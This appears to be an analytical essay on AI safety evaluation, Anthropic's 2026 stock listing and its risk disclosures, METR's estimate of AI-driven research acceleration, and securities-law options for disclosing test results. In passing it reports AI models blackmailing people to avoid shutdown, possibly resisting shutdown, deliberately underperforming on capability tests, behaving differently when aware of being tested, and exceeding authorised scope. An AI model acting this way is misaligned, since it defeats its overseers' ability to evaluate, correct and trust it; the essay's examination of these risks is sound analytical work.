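Making the tests compulsory might also make them worse. Developers currently give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and Anthropic has promised staff to help CAISI's testers. Even if a law required companies to hand over their models, it would be hard to make their engineers do their best to bring out abilities that could prevent a launch.

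How much these objections weigh depends on how quickly an agency corrects its mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the better test was worth 12.5, and a false alarm lost the whole benefit of 100 from releasing a sound model. Suppose instead that the agency reverses a mistaken refusal after 18 days, as Commerce did with Fable 5, and that the benefit is spread evenly over 180 days before a better model replaces this one. A false alarm then costs 10. The test's value rises to

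27 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 5 = 21.05

This assumes that the second look clears sound models but not flawed ones. If that holds, a fast appeal raises the test's value more than a large improvement in its accuracy would. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 5% without an appeal would raise the value only to 17.25.

Giving an agency a fixed time to object to a release would meet many of the concerns on both sides. The American drug law of 1938 worked in a similar way, giving the regulator 60 days to refuse a new medicine. A developer would submit its model and safeguards, and could release the model after, say, 30 days unless the agency refused in writing, with reasons a court could review. This would not satisfy people who think developers should have to prove safety first, because a model nobody understood would go on sale by default. It would also not cover foreign models. The Chinese model Kimi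 K2.7 was among those that found the flaws in Amazon's report, so if American officials refuse a model for an ability it shares with Kimi, attackers can switch to Kimi.

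## Anthropic's stock-market listing and whether evaluation should come first

American law did not require Anthropic to pass a safety test before it sold shares to the public. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* called the offering the biggest ever. By then Anthropic and METR had published a good deal of evidence about the company's models, but little of it concerned the safety of models that Anthropic had not yet released.

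### From a confidential draft to the first trade

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This allows the SEC's staff to ask for changes before competitors and the public can read the filing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic submits the confidential draft |
| 12 August | METR begins an assessment inside the company |
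| 12 September | Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown and backs outside evaluators embedded in AI companies |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and METR publishes its evaluation of the model |
| 29 September | Reuters reports on a draft of the prospectus |
| 26 October | Anthropic files the S-1 publicly |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |
| 19 November | The shares begin trading |

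Ordinary investors therefore had 24 days to read the filing before the first trade, and two weeks to take account of METR's findings.

### What Anthropic told investors about testing

Anthropic's list of risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The length is a poor guide to the danger, because companies warn about everything to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's statements about what is already true are more informative than its warnings.

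*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quoted the September draft, in which Anthropic wrote that models' potential awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Anthropic describes the limitation as current, but the word "potential" makes the awareness sound hypothetical. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describe other passages from the public filing.

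| Subject | Described as true now | Described as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (September draft) | Evaluation awareness limits what Anthropic can learn about safety | Anthropic may discover some abilities only after a serious incident |
| Pace of development | Anthropic's models contribute to its own research | Progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |
| New releases (September draft) | Revenue depends on new models, which arrive in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" | Further development could increase the risk of harm |
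| Misbehaviour | Recent cybersecurity incidents have occurred | Models could resist being shut down, or pass faults on to their successors |

Some of these possibilities had already occurred, at least in tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* noted that Claude 4 had tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic had also been publishing measurements of evaluation awareness for months, so it could have given investors a number instead of the word "potential".

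The passages quoted in the press are about future models in general and include no test results for any particular model. Wang and Soni also found no figure for safety spending in the draft, though Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors, or about 14%, half of Anthropic's share. But SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to describe, so the comparison is weak evidence about which company tests its models more carefully. OpenAI had filed to go public by June, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #172*.

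### What evidence investors had

Two of the published reports used information about models that Anthropic had not released, but neither was a full safety test of the newest one.

| Evidence | What it covered | Did it cover an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August *Risk Report* | Misalignment, automated research and other severe risks | Yes, one that Anthropic calls Model 2 |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 | The company's own tests of that model | No, Anthropic had released it |
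| METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 | Whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic | METR tested it before release and published on release day |
| METR's August to October assessment | How fast Anthropic's models were improving, and why | Yes, but it measured pace, not safety |
| Embedded evaluators | A commitment to give outsiders access | It was a promise, not a result |

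Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. One limit it listed was that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than the company believed. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports a related concern that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills to improve its chances of deployment. According to a post on Webull, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy.

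By 12 November, shortly before the listing, investors had another Anthropic system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) examined it in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to affect something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

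As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A rough correction is possible under strong assumptions. Suppose that audits find misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, that the model never misbehaves when it acts on its awareness of a test, and that the other 57% of transcripts show how it would normally behave. The normal rate is then

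1% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.75%

That correction would be acceptable for most purposes, but much too small if the model recognises tests mainly in the situations where it is most likely to misbehave. Anthropic could check this by rerunning the same scenarios with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and publishing the difference in behaviour.

### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on their assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. The work was equivalent to two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI.

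METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because other developers tune their models more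 closely to benchmarks.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models that the company had not launched, Infobae reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the dates when Anthropic finished training the three recent models: July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. An investor who looked only at products on sale would have underestimated how quickly the company was moving.

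METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight because people answered quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

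The 80% matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold. In the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes it as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. In August, it said it had not reached the threshold and invited METR to check.

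METR's figures leave the answer open. If the pace has doubled, the increase equals the whole of the old pace. Attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

times the old pace, slightly below the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the line, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report had criticised the company for overlooking this kind of acceleration, which can become substantial well before AI automates research completely.

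METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it cut most of the key evidence. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and identify findings that depended on the removed material.

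Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold results that reveal no method. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was of each kind.

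Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August *Risk Report* put the central estimate just below a doubling and added that a larger speedup was plausible. Brinsa is a consultant commenting on METR's work, so this account is second-hand. If it is right, the public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to a doubling.

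McCandlish also said that METR's assessment began well before the plan for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The Los Angeles Times had treated the assessment as part of that plan. On McCandlish's account, investors had both METR's findings and Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, but the findings did not result from that promise.

### The changing promise to wait

In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* pointed out in May 2025 that the pledge was voluntary and that Anthropic itself judged whether it had kept it. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

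Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releases remained, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each release and then itself decides whether the argument is good. The policy still requires the company to write the argument down, so outsiders can criticise it, as METR did in May. But investors cannot use the policy to predict which test result would stop a release.

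At the listing's opening bell, Amodei also promised that Anthropic "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, reads the prospectus as less definite. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does too. He also describes AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan. Amodei's promise is consistent with the prospectus if he meant delays of a few weeks to finish tests, but hard to reconcile with it if he meant a long delay that a rival could exploit.

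### What securities law requires

SEC staff can ask a company to improve its prospectus, but they do not decide whether its products are safe or its shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

American states could once block sales of shares they considered too risky. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators kept ordinary residents from buying Apple's first shares on those grounds. In 1996 Congress took that power away for shares listed on national exchanges.

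Federal rules require a company to disclose the material risks to its own shares, and the SEC discourages generic warnings. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of a possible event against its magnitude, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be material.

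Buyers can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or omitted one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Courts look at what was true when the registration took effect, normally just before trading begins, so Anthropic's responsibility continued after the October filing.

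A risk warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had continued to describe privacy failures as a risk after discovering a serious one. A developer that warns its models "could" attack outside systems should likewise say so if it knows that one already has. Anthropic did cite its recent incidents, which were already public.

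The law also restricts promotion. Before filing, a company can announce a planned offering only in basic terms, as Anthropic did in June. After filing, it must generally make written offers through the prospectus. It can still publish ordinary factual information for customers, which would normally include a system card. A post telling investors how well a secret model did in tests would be much riskier.

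### When a test result would have to come out

No rule requires a company to publish every test result, or even every material fact. A company must disclose information when a rule requires it or when omitting it would make another statement misleading. Whether it must disclose a test result for an unreleased model therefore depends on how much the result matters and on what the prospectus says about the subject.

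The following examples use Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion. The probabilities and losses are invented.

| What the test suggests | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault will delay the launch by a month | 50% | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.01% |
| The government will suspend the company's best model | 10% | $90 billion | $9 billion | 0.5% |
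| The model will cause a disaster | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion | 0.5% |

Anthropic could probably keep the first result to itself. The other two have the same expected loss, although one event is ten times as likely as the other. Courts do not use a fixed percentage to decide what is important enough to disclose, and a reasonable investor might care more about the less likely event because it could destroy half the company. There would be a strong case for disclosing either result, especially if the prospectus described the danger only as something that might happen to any developer.

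Estimating the chance is the hard part, because after one bad test, staff may not know whether they have found a serious flaw or a mistake in the test. A company under pressure to sell its shares can choose to blame the test, and nobody outside will know. Keeping methods secret is not a good reason to withhold a result from investors, because a developer can tell them that an unreleased model broke out of a test environment without explaining how.

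GPT-6.1 Astra would be a difficult case for OpenAI, because investors don't know how often the withheld model went beyond its authorised scope. That frequency could matter a great deal if OpenAI's prospectus described its models as dependable enough for unsupervised work. If the company stated that it had withheld a model for exceeding its authority, readers would at least know to ask how often this happened.

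Nasdaq's rules call for listed companies to disclose material information promptly in most circumstances, although shareholders cannot usually sue over a breach of those rules. Federal law relies mostly on quarterly reports and on disclosures triggered by a list of specific events. There are therefore more ways for bad test results to become public at a listed company than at a private one, but no guarantee that they will.

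### Whether the listing should wait for a test

Hassabis and Amodei want models tested before release. The opinion piece in Common Dreams called for postponing AI companies' stock-market offerings until Congress acts. None of these proposals would require a model to pass an evaluation before its company lists, so anyone arguing for that requirement has to draw on arguments about releases and investor protection.

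Contrary to one part of that case, investors can price a hidden flaw fairly without a test if everybody knows the odds. Suppose shares in a sound company are worth 100, and there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would reduce their value to 80. The shares should then sell for 99. Buyers overpay by 19 if the flaw exists and gain 1 if it does not, so on average they break even (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1).

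The price stops being fair when the company knows more than the buyers. If Anthropic's staff had already found the flaw, the company and the existing shareholders who sold alongside it would be charging 99 for something worth 80. Publishing what the staff knew would solve that problem. A new test would help only if it found something the staff had missed, or if buyers had no reason to trust what the company published. Investor protection is therefore a better reason to disclose existing results, with an independent check that none are missing, than to require a new test.

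Commercial pressure may also grow after a listing. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which analysts punish the company for being slow when OpenAI launches a stronger model. Outside shareholders cannot easily vote for faster releases, because Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the ordinary vote and a trust without a financial interest generally elects most of the board. But a falling share price would make employees poorer and new capital more expensive.

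Anthropic also had large bills whether or not it listed. It had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business alone, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. If the pressure comes after the listing, testing beforehand does little to counter it. A written rule for later releases would help more, particularly if it were in the prospectus, where investors could hold the company to it.

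A stronger reason to act before the listing is that the banks have much more leverage then than after the sale. They can defend themselves against lawsuits by showing that they investigated, so they have a reason to ask for unpublished test results and to hire somebody who can interpret them. The banks could do this without any new law, and the evaluators could work under the confidentiality that already covers the company's accounts.

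The main argument against requiring evaluation before the listing is that selling shares does not expose anyone to a model. The danger comes from training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it, and Anthropic could do all three while private. The sale does raise money for more training, but blocking it would not have stopped Anthropic's next model because, according to thezvi, the company already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

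Results also go out of date. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. Investors would have learned little about Model 4 from a test of Model 2 before the public filing. Waiting for a full evaluation of each new model, however, could postpone the listing indefinitely. METR's assessment of the company's overall pace should remain useful for longer, though METR warned in it that the pace might increase further.

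Finally, a company that chooses when to list can also choose when to be tested. Suppose a flawed model has a 30% chance of passing any one evaluation, and the company can try four independent evaluators and publish only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

For the scheme to be honest, the company would have to register every evaluation in advance and publish all the results, and the evaluator's future work could not depend on the sale going ahead. These precautions make sense for any test, but they matter more when a sale is worth many billions of dollars.

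On balance, the arguments support full disclosure before a listing more than they support a pass mark. Investors can accept a known risk in return for a lower price, but people who might be harmed by a dangerous release don't get that choice. A pass mark therefore belongs at the release or, for the most dangerous models, before internal use.

### Audits and a second prospectus

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a model for checking a company repeatedly instead of testing one product before a sale. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Executives must certify their company's accounts and assess the controls meant to keep them accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor also tests the controls, and a public board inspects the auditors.

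An AI version could have auditors check whether a developer tests every model its rules cover, keeps the bad results, and reports them to someone with the power to stop a release. These controls change more slowly than the models do, so findings about them would stay current for longer. METR's published proposal for recurring assessments covers some of the same topics, including how to analyse internal incidents and whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught.

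The comparison with Sarbanes-Oxley is limited because auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting standards, while nobody has agreed equivalent standards for AI tests. The law also gives a newly listed company until its second annual report before the requirements for internal controls apply, so copying it exactly would improve oversight after a listing without requiring evaluation beforehand.

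A second prospectus would be written for the public instead of investors. In an ordinary prospectus, harm to other people matters mainly when it costs the company money. If a model could do $100 billion of damage and the developer would have to pay only $5 billion of it, investors might reasonably focus on the $5 billion. A public prospectus would describe the full $100 billion of damage, who might suffer it, which tests the developer had run, and how often those tests miss a flaw.

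Anthropic's risk reports already do part of this, so the new document would add the most if it carried legal consequences. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce that duty. With a public prospectus, a regulator or the people at risk would need to be able to challenge misleading statements in court. The developer would also have to update the prospectus with each major release, because people who never bought shares are also exposed to the new model.
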